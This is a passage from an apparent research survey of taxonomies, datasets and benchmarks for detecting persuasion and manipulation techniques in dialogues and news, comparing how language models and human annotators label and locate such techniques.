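The Social Influence Technique Taxonomy (SITT), which Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues published in May 2025, contains 58 techniques in nine categories, about five times as many techniques as MentalManip. It comes with 746 labelled dialogues in Polish and English. SITT has a label for guilt, which MentalManip lacks, as well as labels for shame, embarrassment and showing disappointment. The long list allows very specific labels but leaves some techniques with only two examples each.

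### Building the catalogue

The team drew on three books: *100 Effective Techniques of Social Influence* by Dariusz Dolinski and Tomasz Grzyb, Cialdini's *Influence*, and Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, which describes the mental shortcuts behind quick decisions. Nine expert judges then grouped the techniques into categories. Five of Cialdini's six principles have their own categories, while the sixth, scarcity, appears as a single technique, "unavailability".

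| Category | Techniques | One of them, with an example |
|---|---|---|
| Image | 6 | Labelling: telling a man that, as head of the family, he is sure to decide well for it |
| Context | 7 | Unavailability: a promotion with a closing date and limited stock |
| Information | 7 | Valence framing: stressing what someone stands to lose by skipping a health check |
| Social norms | 5 | "That's how we do it here": reminding residents that their estate sorts its rubbish |
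| Reciprocity | 6 | Give to take: inviting a colleague to lunch, then asking for help at work |
| Emotions | 15 | Anticipatory regret: warning someone that they will be sorry later |
| Liking | 3 | Flattery: praising someone's organising skills before asking for a hand |
| Authority | 1 | Authority of person or science: citing scientists on the greenhouse effect |
| Consistency | 8 | Low ball: asking for five minutes' help with a job that takes much longer |

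Labelling and flattery can both sound like compliments, but flattery is supposed to make the listener like the speaker more, while labelling is supposed to give the listener a description to live up to.

Other techniques need several turns. In foot-in-the-door, a neighbour asks someone to water his flowers while he is away and later asks them to look after his pet. Door-in-the-face starts with the larger request. A pupil asks to skip the homework and, when the teacher refuses, asks for a later deadline, which the pupil wanted from the start. The judges put foot-in-the-door under Consistency, presumably because people who have agreed once tend to keep agreeing. They put door-in-the-face under Reciprocity, because the smaller request looks like a concession that should be returned.

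Some techniques hardly depend on words. The "birthday effect" means asking a favour of someone who has received kind gestures all day. "Default settings" includes insurance policies that renew automatically unless the customer acts. These techniques come from research on influence in general, and they are visible in a transcript only if a character mentions the circumstances.

The catalogue doesn't separate persuasion from manipulation either. Its example of "validation–persuasion" is a dietitian who sympathises with a patient about giving up chocolate and then brings up diabetes, which most people would call good practice.

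### How the pipeline shaped the labels

Of the 746 dialogues, 488 came from MentalManip and 99 from CToMPersu, a set of persuasive dialogues covering many subjects. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, wrote the other 159. It was given a technique's name, definition and some examples, and told to write three new ones that resembled a film or real life more than a textbook. A model that starts from a definition is still likely to write a tidy example of it. The 159 dialogues also average fewer than three per technique, so they added few examples of the techniques that film characters rarely use.

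GPT-4o was also prompted to translate the English dialogues into Polish, find the manipulation in them, think about how to amplify it, and make it much more prominent while keeping the dialogue natural. A second prompt, used to tidy the Polish, allowed considerable changes as long as the manipulation remained. A veiled threat in a film script could therefore have become an open one. MentalManip's original labels may no longer fit these texts, and the influence should be easier to spot than in the scripts.

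The English version of SITT was translated from the finished Polish version, using a prompt whose only requirement was accuracy. Its MentalManip scenes were translated from English into Polish, amplified, and translated back, so their text differs from the original English.

GPT-4o sorted the dialogues into the nine categories before any person labelled them. This step probably affected the labels most, because each of the 11 annotators covered only two categories and received the dialogues that GPT-4o had put in those two.

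Suppose Dana and Tom's exchange went through this process. GPT-4o detects the guilt and files the dialogue under Emotions, where an annotator labels the technique. If GPT-4o misses the reminder that Dana once helped Tom move, the annotators for Reciprocity never see the dialogue, so it gets no reciprocity label. A model that later reports reciprocity would be penalized for a reasonable answer.

Annotators could reject a category that GPT-4o had wrongly assigned, but those responsible for a category it had missed had no chance to add it. GPT-4o was also one of the five models tested later, so it had influenced the answers used to score all five. Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues list the use of a model for this sorting among their limitations and describe it as preliminary.

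The annotators assigned categories to whole texts and techniques to sentences, and a sentence could carry several techniques. The two levels of annotation don't match very well. The Authority category contains only one technique, yet annotators assigned the category to 93 dialogues and the technique to only 19. Perhaps they often sensed an appeal to authority without finding a sentence that met the definition. The study was a pilot and had no calibration session for annotators to settle such questions.

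Experts then checked a sample of each annotator's technique labels against the definitions. They accepted 291 of 341 labels (85%), with rates for individual annotators ranging from 73% to 100%. The two 100% rates come from samples of 15 and 16 labels. The experts checked 30 of the 749 labels assigned by the most prolific annotator and accepted 26.

These checks covered only labels that annotators had assigned, so they don't measure how many techniques the annotators missed. An annotator who marked only the obvious cases would have done well on them. One person found 43 techniques in 215 dialogues, while the prolific annotator found 749 in 255. Some of that difference must come from the categories they handled, since Emotions alone contains 15 techniques, but some may also come from missed techniques.

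### Category first, then technique

The test had two stages. In the first, a model read a dialogue and definitions of the nine categories, then listed the categories that applied. The prompt included a warning not to force an answer, since the text might contain no influence. In the second stage, the model received the techniques to choose from and named the ones it found.

The team tested five models from 2024 or early 2025: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama-3.1-70B, Mixtral-8x22B and PLLuM, a Polish model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June 2024, had the best results in Polish, with a micro-averaged F1 of 0.45 on categories and 0.31 on techniques. Llama-3.1-70B scored 0.39 and 0.20 on the English version.

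| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Polish dialogues | Dialogues with the category | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotions | 576 | 0.94 | 0.47 | 0.62 |
| Information | 368 | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| Liking | 167 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Reciprocity | 92 | 0.75 | 0.36 | 0.49 |
| Authority | 93 | 0.71 | 0.27 | 0.39 |
| Social norms | 153 | 0.85 | 0.22 | 0.35 |
| Image | 312 | 0.83 | 0.21 | 0.33 |
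| Context | 257 | 0.39 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| Consistency | 232 | 0.75 | 0.08 | 0.14 |

About three quarters of the categories Claude assigned were right, but it found only about a third of those the annotators had marked. Several models had the opposite problem on MentalManip, where they were oversensitive. The warning against forcing an answer may be one reason for Claude's low recall. Another is that a typical SITT dialogue has three categories, so a model that stops after the most obvious one will miss the rest.

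When Claude missed a category in the first stage, it could not name any of that category's techniques in the second. Claude found 47% of the dialogues in the Emotions category and named guilt in 28% of the dialogues that contained it. If guilt was about as easy to place in its category as the other emotions, then out of every 100 guilt dialogues, Claude missed the category in 53 and missed guilt itself in another 19. It therefore recognised guilt in 28 of the 47 dialogues where it had found the right category, or about 60%. The technique scores thus understate how well the model could tell techniques apart.

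Wrong categories also cause errors, because the second prompt tells the model that the text demonstrates social influence, which encourages it to choose a technique from whatever list it has. "Similarity", a technique in the Liking category, appeared in only five dialogues. Claude found two of them and raised more than 50 false alarms.

Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues suggest that Context and Consistency were hard because they depend on knowledge of the situation or the person that readers must supply. That seems plausible, but each category also contains very different techniques. Context includes a limited-time offer, a deliberately confusing sales pitch and an invitation to speak at a conference eight months away. On some readings, these techniques share a psychological mechanism, but their wording has very little in common.

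Claude never correctly identified 11 of the 58 techniques, and eight of those belong to Context or Consistency:

- Context: framing, disrupt-then-reframe, asking well in advance, and arranging a face-to-face meeting
- Consistency: "that's not all", default settings, low ball, and "even a penny will help"
- Other categories: "the only request", asking someone to justify a refusal, and physiological arousal

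Most of these are too rare to support a conclusion. Two dialogues contained a face-to-face meeting and five a low ball, but "That's not all", in which a seller keeps adding benefits to an offer, has 49 examples. That is a surprising number for a collection drawn mostly from film scenes about personal conflict, and the annotators may have stretched the definition in a way no model could infer from the prompt.

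The high scores are just as unreliable. Claude's best result, an F1 of 0.80 on the birthday effect, came from two correct detections and one false alarm. Twenty-three techniques have fewer than ten examples. Among those with at least 100, Claude's F1 was 0.70 for validation–persuasion, 0.52 for fear and anxiety, and 0.41 for guilt.

Scores were higher on average in Polish than in English, as expected given that annotators had labelled the Polish text. GPT-4o, however, got identical results in both languages. The team attributes this to GPT-4o having translated the text and to a second round of annotation not having taken place yet. Neither obviously explains identical numbers, so GPT-4o's scores are somewhat suspect.

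This test did not use the annotators' sentence markings because the team thought they first needed expensive checking. Markiewicz and colleagues later published span labels for part of the collection.

### Which techniques are manipulative?

Annotators can use SITT to identify a technique without deciding whether its use was fair. Muir, Dewdney and colleagues (2025), in *Social Influence across conversational contexts*, asked the people on the receiving end about fairness. They searched three databases, screened 2,129 records, and kept techniques that appeared in more than one kind of conversation, such as negotiation, family life and online grooming. They listed 42 techniques under seven strategies: rapport and liking, negotiating, appeals to emotion, appeals to logic, appeals to authority, social proof, and pressure.

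The researchers dropped two techniques that confused people in a pilot. 164 people in the UK rated the other 40 on a scale where 1 meant persuasion, 4 manipulation and 7 coercion. They also rated how harmful each technique seemed, how well it would work on them, how much choice it left them and how hidden the speaker's intentions would be. Presenting logical reasons had the lowest average on the main scale, at 1.92, and threats had the highest, at 6.60. Guilt averaged 4.49, slightly to the coercive side of manipulation.

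Participants judged friendliness and humour to be among the most covert techniques but also among the least harmful. They thought threats and intimidation were obvious, and guilt fairly obvious. Muir and colleagues had expected hidden intentions to go with manipulation. The results are a problem for any definition of manipulation based on concealment, and they support the philosophers' objection about guilt trips.

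A cluster analysis, which groups similar ratings, found one cluster for persuasion and another that combined manipulation with coercion. Eighteen techniques belonged mainly to the first and 12 to the second. The other 10, including emotional pleas, promises of reward and simply making a request, could have gone in either.

However, participants rated short descriptions, and the instructions asked them to imagine someone pushing them towards something they might not want to do, such as handing over money or stealing from an employer. A request looks worse in that setting than between friends. The ratings are useful for choosing which labels deserve a warning, but not for deciding whether a request in a particular conversation was manipulative.

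*SafePersuasion* (Kong, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) labels each technique in advance as either rational persuasion or manipulation. Four are rational persuasion: logical appeals, empirical evidence, personal disclosure and questions that encourage reflection. Six are manipulation: appeals to authority, negative emotional appeals, "othering" (setting us against them), scarcity, social conformity and status quo bias.

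Their data are 1,887 short comments from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people try to change each other's opinions. Two older OpenAI models selected comments that looked like persuasion, and two of the authors labelled them. The two labellers did six practice rounds, with discussion after each, and over the last two they reached a kappa of 0.69 to 0.71 on the choice between rational persuasion and manipulation. They then divided the remaining 1,700 comments between them. Of the 1,100 comments the models had picked as manipulative, they labelled at least 265 as rational persuasion.

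Kong and colleagues then tested three models released between September 2024 and April 2025. The table gives their accuracy when the prompt included a few examples. For the two technique columns, the models were told which of the two families the comment belonged to.

| Accuracy on SafePersuasion | Rational or manipulative | Which rational technique | Which manipulative technique |
|---|---|---|---|
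| Always giving the commonest answer | 62% | 67% | 66% |
| GPT-4.1 | 75% | 62% | 62% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 73% | 78% | 67% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 70% | 57% | 58% |

The technique scores look much weaker against the top row, which is calculated from the published label counts. Claude 3.5 Haiku was barely more accurate than a program that always answers "negative emotional appeal", and GPT-4.1 was less accurate than the program. Accuracy understates the models' ability here, because the constant answer would have a macro F1 of only 0.20, against 0.49 for Claude 3.5 Haiku. The models could recognise some of the rarer techniques but made errors on the common one.

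Without examples in the prompt, the models tended to label comments as manipulative. Claude 3.5 Haiku caught 90% of the manipulative comments but also flagged nearly half of the rational ones. Adding a few examples to the prompt reduced its recall from 90% to 59% and raised its precision from 53% to 67%.

The bigger problem with SafePersuasion is that it labels each technique as safe or unsafe regardless of how it is used. Citing a relevant expert counts as manipulative, while inventing a touching childhood story could pass as rational. Participants in Muir and colleagues' study would have drawn the line elsewhere. They rated reminders of scarcity mostly as persuasion and split on appeals to social norms. The comments also appear without the surrounding discussion, so a question that encouraged reflection might look the same as one that mocked someone.

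### Fine labels and coarse ones

Someone who sees a fine-grained label such as "door-in-the-face" can understand what happened and respond by judging the second request by itself. "Appeal to reciprocity" is less helpful, and "manipulation" might just start an argument. Researchers can also merge fine-grained labels later, whereas splitting a coarse category means labelling the data again.

But the more techniques a scheme has, the fewer examples there are of each. SITT has about 2,180 technique labels in the Claude test, an average of 38 per technique, and more than half of them fall under Emotions. *A Corpus of Persuasion Techniques in Slavic Languages* (Piskorski, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2026) uses a medium-sized scheme of 25 techniques under six strategies for parliamentary debates and social media. It has about 7,500 marked passages, or roughly 300 per technique.

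Detecting whether a text contains any persuasion technique is usually easier than identifying which ones it contains. *LLMs for Detection and Classification of Persuasion Techniques in Slavic Parliamentary Debates* (2025) describes a system that used two OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and o4-mini, for both tasks. On Polish text, its F1 was 81.6% for deciding whether a paragraph contained any of 25 techniques and 41.9% for naming them. Part of this gap exists because a model that mistakes flattery for fear is still correct that the paragraph contains a technique.

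Merging techniques into categories helps less when the techniques are dissimilar. Claude's F1 was 0.57 for foot-in-the-door, though on only five examples, compared with 0.14 for the whole Consistency category. A coarse label can also hide distinctions that matter to the user. For example, SITT's Emotions category includes guilt trips, jokes about a dirty floor and warnings about life insurance.

The SITT team later used a shorter list in *IMPACTeen* (Szczęsny, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues, 2026), keeping 20 techniques that seemed likely in conversations with teenagers. DeepSeek-V3 wrote the texts, people edited more than half of them for realism, and 1,021 were kept. This time five people labelled nearly every text: a teenager (aged 18 or 19), a parent, a teacher, a psychologist and a communication expert. A technique became a gold label if at least three of the five chose it.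 A psychologist chose the label for the 84 texts in which no technique got three votes.

In one text, a mother objects to her son Kuba's ripped jeans and tells him that their family has always cared about appearance. A teenage annotator and a communication expert both marked anticipatory regret and "that's how we do it here". The teenager also marked fear and similarity. The expert also marked "everyone knows it", and explained in a comment that Kuba used this technique when he said that everybody wears such jeans. The two annotators agreed on two of the five techniques that at least one of them had marked, an overlap of 0.40. The average between pairs of annotators across the dataset was 0.36.

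So even with 20 techniques, people choose quite different sets. They also didn't agree much on the simplest question, which was how clearly influence was present. Szczęsny and colleagues found a weighted kappa of 0.41 for these ratings, although nearly all the texts contained some influence, which tends to lower kappa.

The annotators did not always agree with themselves either. Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues (2026), in *How Annotation Trains Annotators*, had each person label 30 of these texts again after about two weeks of work on others. On average, annotators kept 65% of their original labels for a technique. They kept about 75% for door-in-the-face and flattery, but only 41% for "liking", which they often changed to "labelling". They also swapped "gratitude" for "give to take" and one appeal to group identity for another. These pairs are good candidates for merging, since annotators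 still confused them after weeks of working with the definitions.

The same study tested DeepSeek-V3.2, an open model from late 2025, against the majority labels. Its overlap with them was 0.38 with instructions alone and 0.54 with 30 labelled examples from the annotators' second attempt. The gain suggests that definitions alone leave out much of what the annotators meant by a technique. Neither score can be compared directly with the annotators' 0.36, which measures overlap between individuals. The models did much worse when the researchers accepted any technique marked by two of the five annotators instead of three, probably because many of the additional labels reflected one or two people's reading of an ambiguous line.

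## How language models mark passages: evidence from propaganda in news

Researchers used news articles to develop the methods for marking influence techniques in text, and dialogue studies later adopted them. Earlier work on propaganda had often labelled every article according to its outlet. Da San Martino, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Propaganda in News Articles*, argued for labelling passages instead. They had six experts read articles from propagandistic and other outlets and mark passages that used any of 18 techniques, such as loaded language, name-calling and appeals to fear. The contest described in *SemEval-2020 Task 11* (2020) used 536 articles with 8,981 marked passages and a shorter list of 14 techniques.

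An article has one writer and no replies, so labelling it avoids some of the problems of labelling a conversation. But the model still has to mark the exact words that each label applies to, which is awkward for a chatbot.

### Tagging every token

An opinion column might say, "The flood was a disaster, and the mayor is a disaster." The first "a disaster" fairly describes a flood, but the second is loaded language, so a detector should mark only the second.

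The older approach uses an encoder, a model that reads the whole text and computes a representation of each token (a word or piece of a word). An added layer turns each representation into a tag. In the BIO scheme, B marks the beginning of a span, I marks a token inside it and O marks a token outside any span. The tags for "the mayor is a disaster" are O, O, O, B, I, which mark "a disaster" as the span. Because each tag belongs to one token, the span's location is clear even if the same words appear elsewhere in the text.

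If each token gets only one tag, the tags cannot show two techniques in the same place, and "a disaster" could also be name-calling. Some systems therefore predict separately whether each technique is present at each token. The larger drawback is that an encoder needs many marked examples to train on, and a new list of techniques requires new examples.

### Three ways to point at a passage

A large language model can work from instructions alone, but it produces new text and has no built-in way to label text it has read. It has to identify the passage in its answer, and a program then looks for that passage in the original. *Strategies for Span Labeling with Large Language Models* (Semin, Dušek and Kasner, 2026) sorts the ways of doing this into three families.

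In **tagging**, the model copies out the sentence and puts markers around the second "a disaster". This fails when the copy isn't exact, and models tend to correct typos and capitals. If the original said "the the mayor" and the model dropped the extra word, every later position would be off by four characters. Copying a whole article to mark three phrases also uses many output tokens.

With **indexing**, the model gives the positions of the first and last characters, here 44 and 53. Models process text as tokens rather than individual characters, so these numbers are informed guesses. An answer of 41 to 50, three characters too early, would mark "is a disas".

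**Matching.** The model quotes the passage, and the program searches the text for that quotation. Markiewicz and colleagues use this method in their EmoSocInflu prompts. But "a disaster" occurs twice in the example, and a program that takes the first match will wrongly mark the one describing the flood. The model can specify the second occurrence, but that again requires it to count. If the model changes even one character of the quotation, the program may find no match.

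### GPT-4 and the wrong positions

An early test shows how much the output format can matter. *Large Language Models for Propaganda Span Annotation* (Hasanain, Ahmad and Alam, 2023) asked GPT-4 to look for 23 propaganda techniques in 6,002 paragraphs of Arabic news and to return each passage it found with its start and end positions. GPT-4 scored a micro-averaged F1 of 0.050, with partial credit for overlapping spans.

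GPT-4 often quoted a suitable passage but miscounted its position in the text. When the researchers ignored GPT-4's numbers and used the first place where each quotation occurred, F1 rose to 0.117, more than double the earlier score. This method can still mark the wrong place when the quoted words occur more than once. In the example above, it would always choose the flood.

The corrected score was still poor, so the team gave GPT-4 more help. Three people had annotated each paragraph, and two experts had reviewed their annotations to produce the gold labels.

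| GPT-4's role (2023 version) | What it received besides the paragraph | F1 as returned | F1 with corrected positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator | The list of techniques | 0.050 | 0.117 |
| Selector | Techniques the three annotators had named | 0.137 | 0.297 |
| Consolidator | Those techniques and the passages marked | 0.671 | 0.670 |

The consolidator's score is less impressive because GPT-4 was choosing among human marks, and experts produced the gold labels by revising those same marks. Using GPT-4 this way could still save money, because the second round of annotation needs the most experienced people. Hasanain and colleagues also trained AraBERT, a small Arabic encoder, on each set of labels. On new paragraphs, it scored 0.335 when trained on the consolidator's labels and 0.387 when trained on the experts' labels.

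Jose and Greenstadt (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Good at Detecting Propaganda?*, reported a wider gap in English. GPT-4's best macro F1 on six techniques was 0.16, against 0.67 for a system built on the encoder RoBERTa. However, the 0.67 comes from the SemEval-2020 contest, where systems received the passages already marked and only had to name the techniques. An older encoder that also had to find the passages scored 0.14, about the same as GPT-4.

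### Comparing the formats

Semin and colleagues compared the three families on four tasks, none of which involved propaganda. The models had to find grammatical errors, translation errors, word patterns in random text, and names of people, places and organisations. The pattern task was artificial and designed to contain repeated passages, only some of which were correct answers.

The table gives F1 scores (in percent) on two of the tasks for Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from late 2024.

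| Output format | Names | Repeated patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Tags written into a copy of the text | 82.8 | 79.5 |
| Character positions | 27.7 | 36.6 |
| Character positions, with numbers added to the input | 70.0 | 84.4 |
| Quotation | 81.7 | 48.5 |
| Quotation with occurrence number | 81.6 | 86.5 |

Having the model give only positions worked badly on every task. Writing the position before each word of the input helped a great deal on these two tasks, though the numbers interrupt the text and may have made it harder for the model to understand. Quotation worked well for names, which seldom repeat within a passage, but badly for repeated patterns unless the model also gave an occurrence number. Tagging was the most consistent method across all four tasks.

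The result on repeated patterns is a reason for caution with dialogue, because people repeat themselves and the same words can serve a different purpose each time. For example, "I'm fine" might be sincere at the start of an argument and a guilt trip by the end.

The team's own method, LogitMatch, prevents misquotation by restricting what the model can write. At each step a language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and LogitMatch removes the tokens that would break the quotation:

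1. While the model writes the other parts of its answer, LogitMatch leaves it alone.
2. When the model opens a quotation, LogitMatch allows only tokens that occur in the input.
3. From then on, the model can either continue with the text that follows in the input or close the quotation. After "mayor", it can write "is" or stop.

With LogitMatch, every quotation matches something in the input. The benefit was clearest for grammatical errors, where the input had unusual spacing that models tended to correct. Mistral Small's F1 on that task rose from 15.5% to 23.0%, though it scored 31.3% with tags. For names, LogitMatch helped Gemma 4 slightly but lowered Llama 3.3's score by about two points. The method doesn't determine which occurrence of a repeated passage a quotation refers to. It also needs access to the model's token scores during generation, so it suits models that researchers run themselves.

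*ProBel* (Kmainasi, Shahroor and colleagues, 2026) compared two of the formats, tags and quotation with an occurrence number. The team fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from 2024, on Arabic and English news and social media posts labelled with 23 propaganda techniques. Tags worked better in Arabic, and quotation worked better in English. The best F1 for finding and naming passages was about 0.42 in Arabic and 0.26 in English. The Arabic task may have been easier because three techniques account for most of its labels. Even with the better format and thousands of training examples, the model missed or misplaced most of the passages that annotators had marked.

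### Exact passages are the hard part

Kmainasi and colleagues also trained one version of the model on several tasks together. It achieved a macro F1 of 0.76 in Arabic and 0.74 in English on deciding whether a text contained any propaganda. Performance generally fell as the task became more specific, from identifying a broad category to naming a technique to marking a passage. *Can GPT-4 Identify Propaganda?* (2024) had reported the same decline for GPT-4 two years earlier.

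Newer general-purpose models did not do better on the easier task of detecting whether propaganda was present. Given only instructions, GPT-5 scored 0.65 in Arabic and 0.66 in English, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.51 and 0.67. The small fine-tuned model beat both, probably for the same reason that small fine-tuned models beat general-purpose models on MentalManip.

Marking passages and classifying texts are also partly separate skills. When the team trained the model only to mark passages, it got worse at deciding whether a text contained propaganda. When they trained it only to classify texts, it couldn't find where the passages began and ended.

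One remedy is to mark whole sentences instead of exact phrases. In *When Agents Persuade* (2026), Jose, Roongta and Greenstadt trained RoBERTa to detect six techniques in the 2019 news corpus, and they report that F1 rose from 0.30 to 0.82 when they made this switch. Some of the gain may have come from other changes, such as training a separate classifier for each technique, but its size suggests that exact boundaries cause much of the trouble. A highlighted sentence would be enough for many readers, but it would be less useful in the disaster example, where one sentence contains both a fair description and an unfair one.

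### Six models against the experts

Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs as Span Annotators*, gave 100 articles from the 2019 corpus, averaging about 900 words each, to six models released in late 2024 and early 2025. The prompt listed the 18 techniques and asked for a reason, a quotation and the technique's number for each passage. A program then searched each article for the quotations.

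| Annotator | Passages marked | Average length in characters | F1, technique must match | F1, any technique | Gamma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 1,439 | 40 | | | |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 1,864 | 54 | 0.14 | 0.34 | 0.20 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 803 | 59 | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.16 |
| o3-mini | 376 | 65 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 459 | 89 | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 574 | 92 | 0.07 | 0.23 | 0.09 |
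| GPT-4o | 246 | 91 | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.07 |

Most of the models marked fewer and longer passages than the experts did, and both differences lower the score. Suppose an expert marks "a disaster" (10 characters) and a model marks "the mayor is a disaster" (23 characters). Recall is 1, but precision is 10/23, so F1 is only 0.61, even though many readers would accept the model's answer. If the model also labeled the passage name-calling where the expert chose loaded language, F1 would be 0 under the stricter measure, which requires the technique to match. Such labeling errors were common, and scores were at least two and a half times as high when the technique didn't have to match.

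GPT-4o marked about a sixth as many passages as the experts, so its recall would have been low even if every mark had been right.

#### The gamma measure

Cohen's kappa doesn't work for spans, because it needs a fixed list of items that both annotators have judged. Two people marking an article may choose different passages and different numbers of them. Gamma gets round this in four steps:

1. Pair each passage with the most similar one from the other annotator, choosing the pairing that works best for the whole text. Some passages may have no partner.
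2. Measure how far apart the two passages in each pair are, and whether their labels differ. Passages without a partner also count against agreement. The total is the "disorder".
3. Estimate how much disorder chance alone would produce.
4. Compute gamma = 1 − (observed disorder / expected disorder).

If the observed disorder is 0.6 and chance would give 0.9, gamma is 0.33. Perfect agreement gives 1, chance gives 0, and agreement worse than chance gives a negative score. If one person marks "the mayor" and another marks "a disaster", F1 is 0 because the marks share no characters, but gamma gives some credit because they are close. Gamma is undefined when either annotator marks nothing, so Kasner and colleagues left those texts out of the gamma scores and measured them separately.

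They compare the models with a gamma of 0.31 between the original experts, before those experts had reconciled their marks. The best model, Gemini, scored 0.20. The comparison is rough because, according to Jose and colleagues, the experts' initial gamma was 0.30 to 0.34 for the passages alone and 0.24 to 0.28 when the techniques counted too. The lower range is the fairer match for the models' scores, and Gemini comes fairly close to it. After consolidation, the experts' gamma rose to 0.39–0.74, well above any model's score.

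#### What the reasons added

Kasner and colleagues tested whether asking models for reasons helped on a different task, in which two models looked for errors in 84 computer-written texts, such as weather forecasts and football reports.

| F1 on error marking, 2025 | Llama 3.3 70B | DeepSeek-R1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Standard prompt, with reasons | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| No reasons | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| No detailed guidelines | 0.11 | 0.20 |
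| Five examples added | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Step-by-step reasoning added | 0.09 | 0.24 |

Leaving out the reasons made almost no difference. Detailed guidelines mattered more, especially for Llama 3.3. When prompted to reason step by step, Llama 3.3 avoided many errors, and its marks fell from 2.4 to 0.8 per text.

The propaganda prompt contained only the task, the output format and the list of techniques, with no detailed guidelines. A similar prompt nearly halved Llama 3.3's score on the other task, so better instructions might have raised the propaganda scores as well.

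Reasons make the marks easier to check, even if they don't improve them. The researchers examined 108 of the propaganda annotations by hand, 18 from each model, without knowing which model had produced them. They judged 55 of the marks and 56 of the reasons fully correct. For o3-mini, 15 of the 18 marks and 15 of the 18 reasons were fully correct, although its F1 was only 0.09. On the error-marking task, GPT-4o occasionally flagged a passage as an error and then explained that it was accurate.

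The hand check is more favourable to the models than F1 for two reasons. It covers only what the models marked, not what they missed, and an annotation can look reasonable even if the experts chose something else. Across the two tasks, the annotations judged correct shared only 24% of their characters with human annotations of the same category. The researchers then checked 108 human annotations from the error-marking task and found 49 of them fully correct. Those came from paid crowdworkers, so they are weak evidence about the propaganda experts' accuracy, but they show that errors in a gold standard can partly explain low overlap with it.

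### Recent contests

The best published system in a recent contest on marking manipulation returned to tagging. *The UNLP 2025 Shared Task on Detecting Social Media Manipulation* (Kyslyi, Romanyshyn and Sydorskyi, 2025) describes the contest, which used 9,557 posts in Ukrainian and Russian from Ukrainian Telegram channels. Media experts had marked the manipulative passages, and teams in the span track had to find them but did not have to name the technique.

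The winning team, GA, started from Gemma 2 27B, a generative model. Such models process text from left to right, so at "a" in "the mayor is a disaster", the model has no access to "disaster", the word that makes the phrase loaded. GA changed the model so that each token could draw on the words both before and after it, then trained it to fill in missing words in Ukrainian and Russian news. Finally, the team trained it to label each character as manipulative or not, and combined several versions trained on different parts of the data.

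This system had an F1 of 0.641. The runner-up scored 0.605 with BIO tags from XLM-RoBERTa, a far smaller encoder from 2019. *Hidden Persuasion* (Akhynko, Kosovan and Trokhymovych, 2025) came third with 0.600, using the same encoder. The team also trained one model to both find passages and name techniques, which helped only slightly.

These scores are much higher than those on news articles, but the task was easier. The scoring did not penalize a system for mistaking one technique for another, and about two thirds of the posts were manipulative. Kyslyi and colleagues acknowledge that the training and test posts could come from the same channels and the same weeks, so the scores may overstate performance on channels outside the training data.

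A newer contest, described in *FadeIT at EVALITA 2026* (Ramponi and Tonelli, 2026), asked systems to find 20 types of fallacy in Italian social media posts about migration, climate change and public health. Its dataset comes from *Fine-grained Fallacy Detection with Human Label Variation* (Ramponi, Daffara and Tonelli, 2025), which handled disagreement between annotators differently by keeping more than one version of the gold annotation and treating each as equally valid. One annotator could then mark "a disaster" and another "the mayor is a disaster", and a model's answer would not have to match a single preferred version.

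## Locating emotional pressure in dialogue: the EmoSocInflu span study

In the first of two studies published in March 2026, Markiewicz and colleagues tested six language models on 238 Polish dialogues from the SITT collection. Each model had to name the emotional techniques in a dialogue and then quote the sentences where they appeared. The team released the dialogues and their labels as EmoSocInflu.

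The labels cover 11 of SITT's 15 emotional techniques. The other four, which include humour and exploiting a good mood, had fewer than 25 annotations each.

| Technique | What the speaker does |
|---|---|
| Emotional see-saw | Swings the listener abruptly from bad feelings to good ones, or the reverse |
| Fear and anxiety | Arouses moderate fear |
| Anticipatory regret | Warns the listener that they will be sorry later |
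| Taking advantage of a bad mood | Builds a request on the listener's existing irritation or gloom |
| Guilt | Makes the listener feel guilty, so that granting a request brings relief |
| Shame | Does the same with shame, for example over poor results at work |
| Embarrassment | Makes the listener feel awkward, so that agreeing repairs their image |
| Showing disappointment | Expresses disappointment so that the listener makes up for it |
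| Positive cognitive state | Arouses curiosity with a trick or riddle, then makes a request |
| Power of the word "love" | Evokes love or a strong bond |
| Cognitive exhaustion | Exploits the listener's tiredness, or causes it first |

Some of these are hard to tell apart. The speaker "was counting on your support" in the catalogue's example of guilt and "could always count on you" in its example of disappointment. Dana's remark about the sofa could fit either label. A model that chose disappointment where the annotators chose guilt would get no credit, even if its interpretation of the scene was correct.

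### How people marked the sentences

Eleven annotators in their twenties marked the dialogues first, with two assigned to each dialogue. Three were studying psychology, and the others had backgrounds in management, law or journalism. All had taken courses on social influence and received training in the definitions. They marked whole sentences rather than phrases.

Three psychologists with doctorates then corrected the marks. Each dialogue went to one of them, who removed or changed marks that didn't fit the definitions and added missing ones. This stage reduced the collection from 247 dialogues to 238, because in nine of them either the annotators couldn't point to a particular passage or the psychologist rejected all their marks.

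One published example resembles a horror film. A sculptor tells a visitor that the work will last thousands of years and that the visitor will stay there, frozen in time and beautiful for ever. The visitor suspects that other people are in the building. The sculptor offers to show where they are, but only after making the sculpture, and suggests that they pose "Naturally, like a couple." The visitor thinks this could be interesting.

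The gold annotation labels the suggested pose "the power of the word 'love'", although nobody uses the word. It labels the whole speech about thousands of years "positive cognitive state". The offer to reveal the others afterwards is unlabeled, but it seems closer to the definition of positive cognitive state, since the sculptor withholds an answer to get the visitor to cooperate. A model that quoted the offer would lose points even though the choice is reasonable.

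### Naming the technique, then finding it

The test followed a design that Hasanain and colleagues had used for propaganda:

1. The prompt tells the model that the dialogue shows social influence and gives it a list of techniques. The model answers with the numbers of those it finds, followed by its reasons.
2. The researchers compare these answers with the gold labels and keep only the correct ones.
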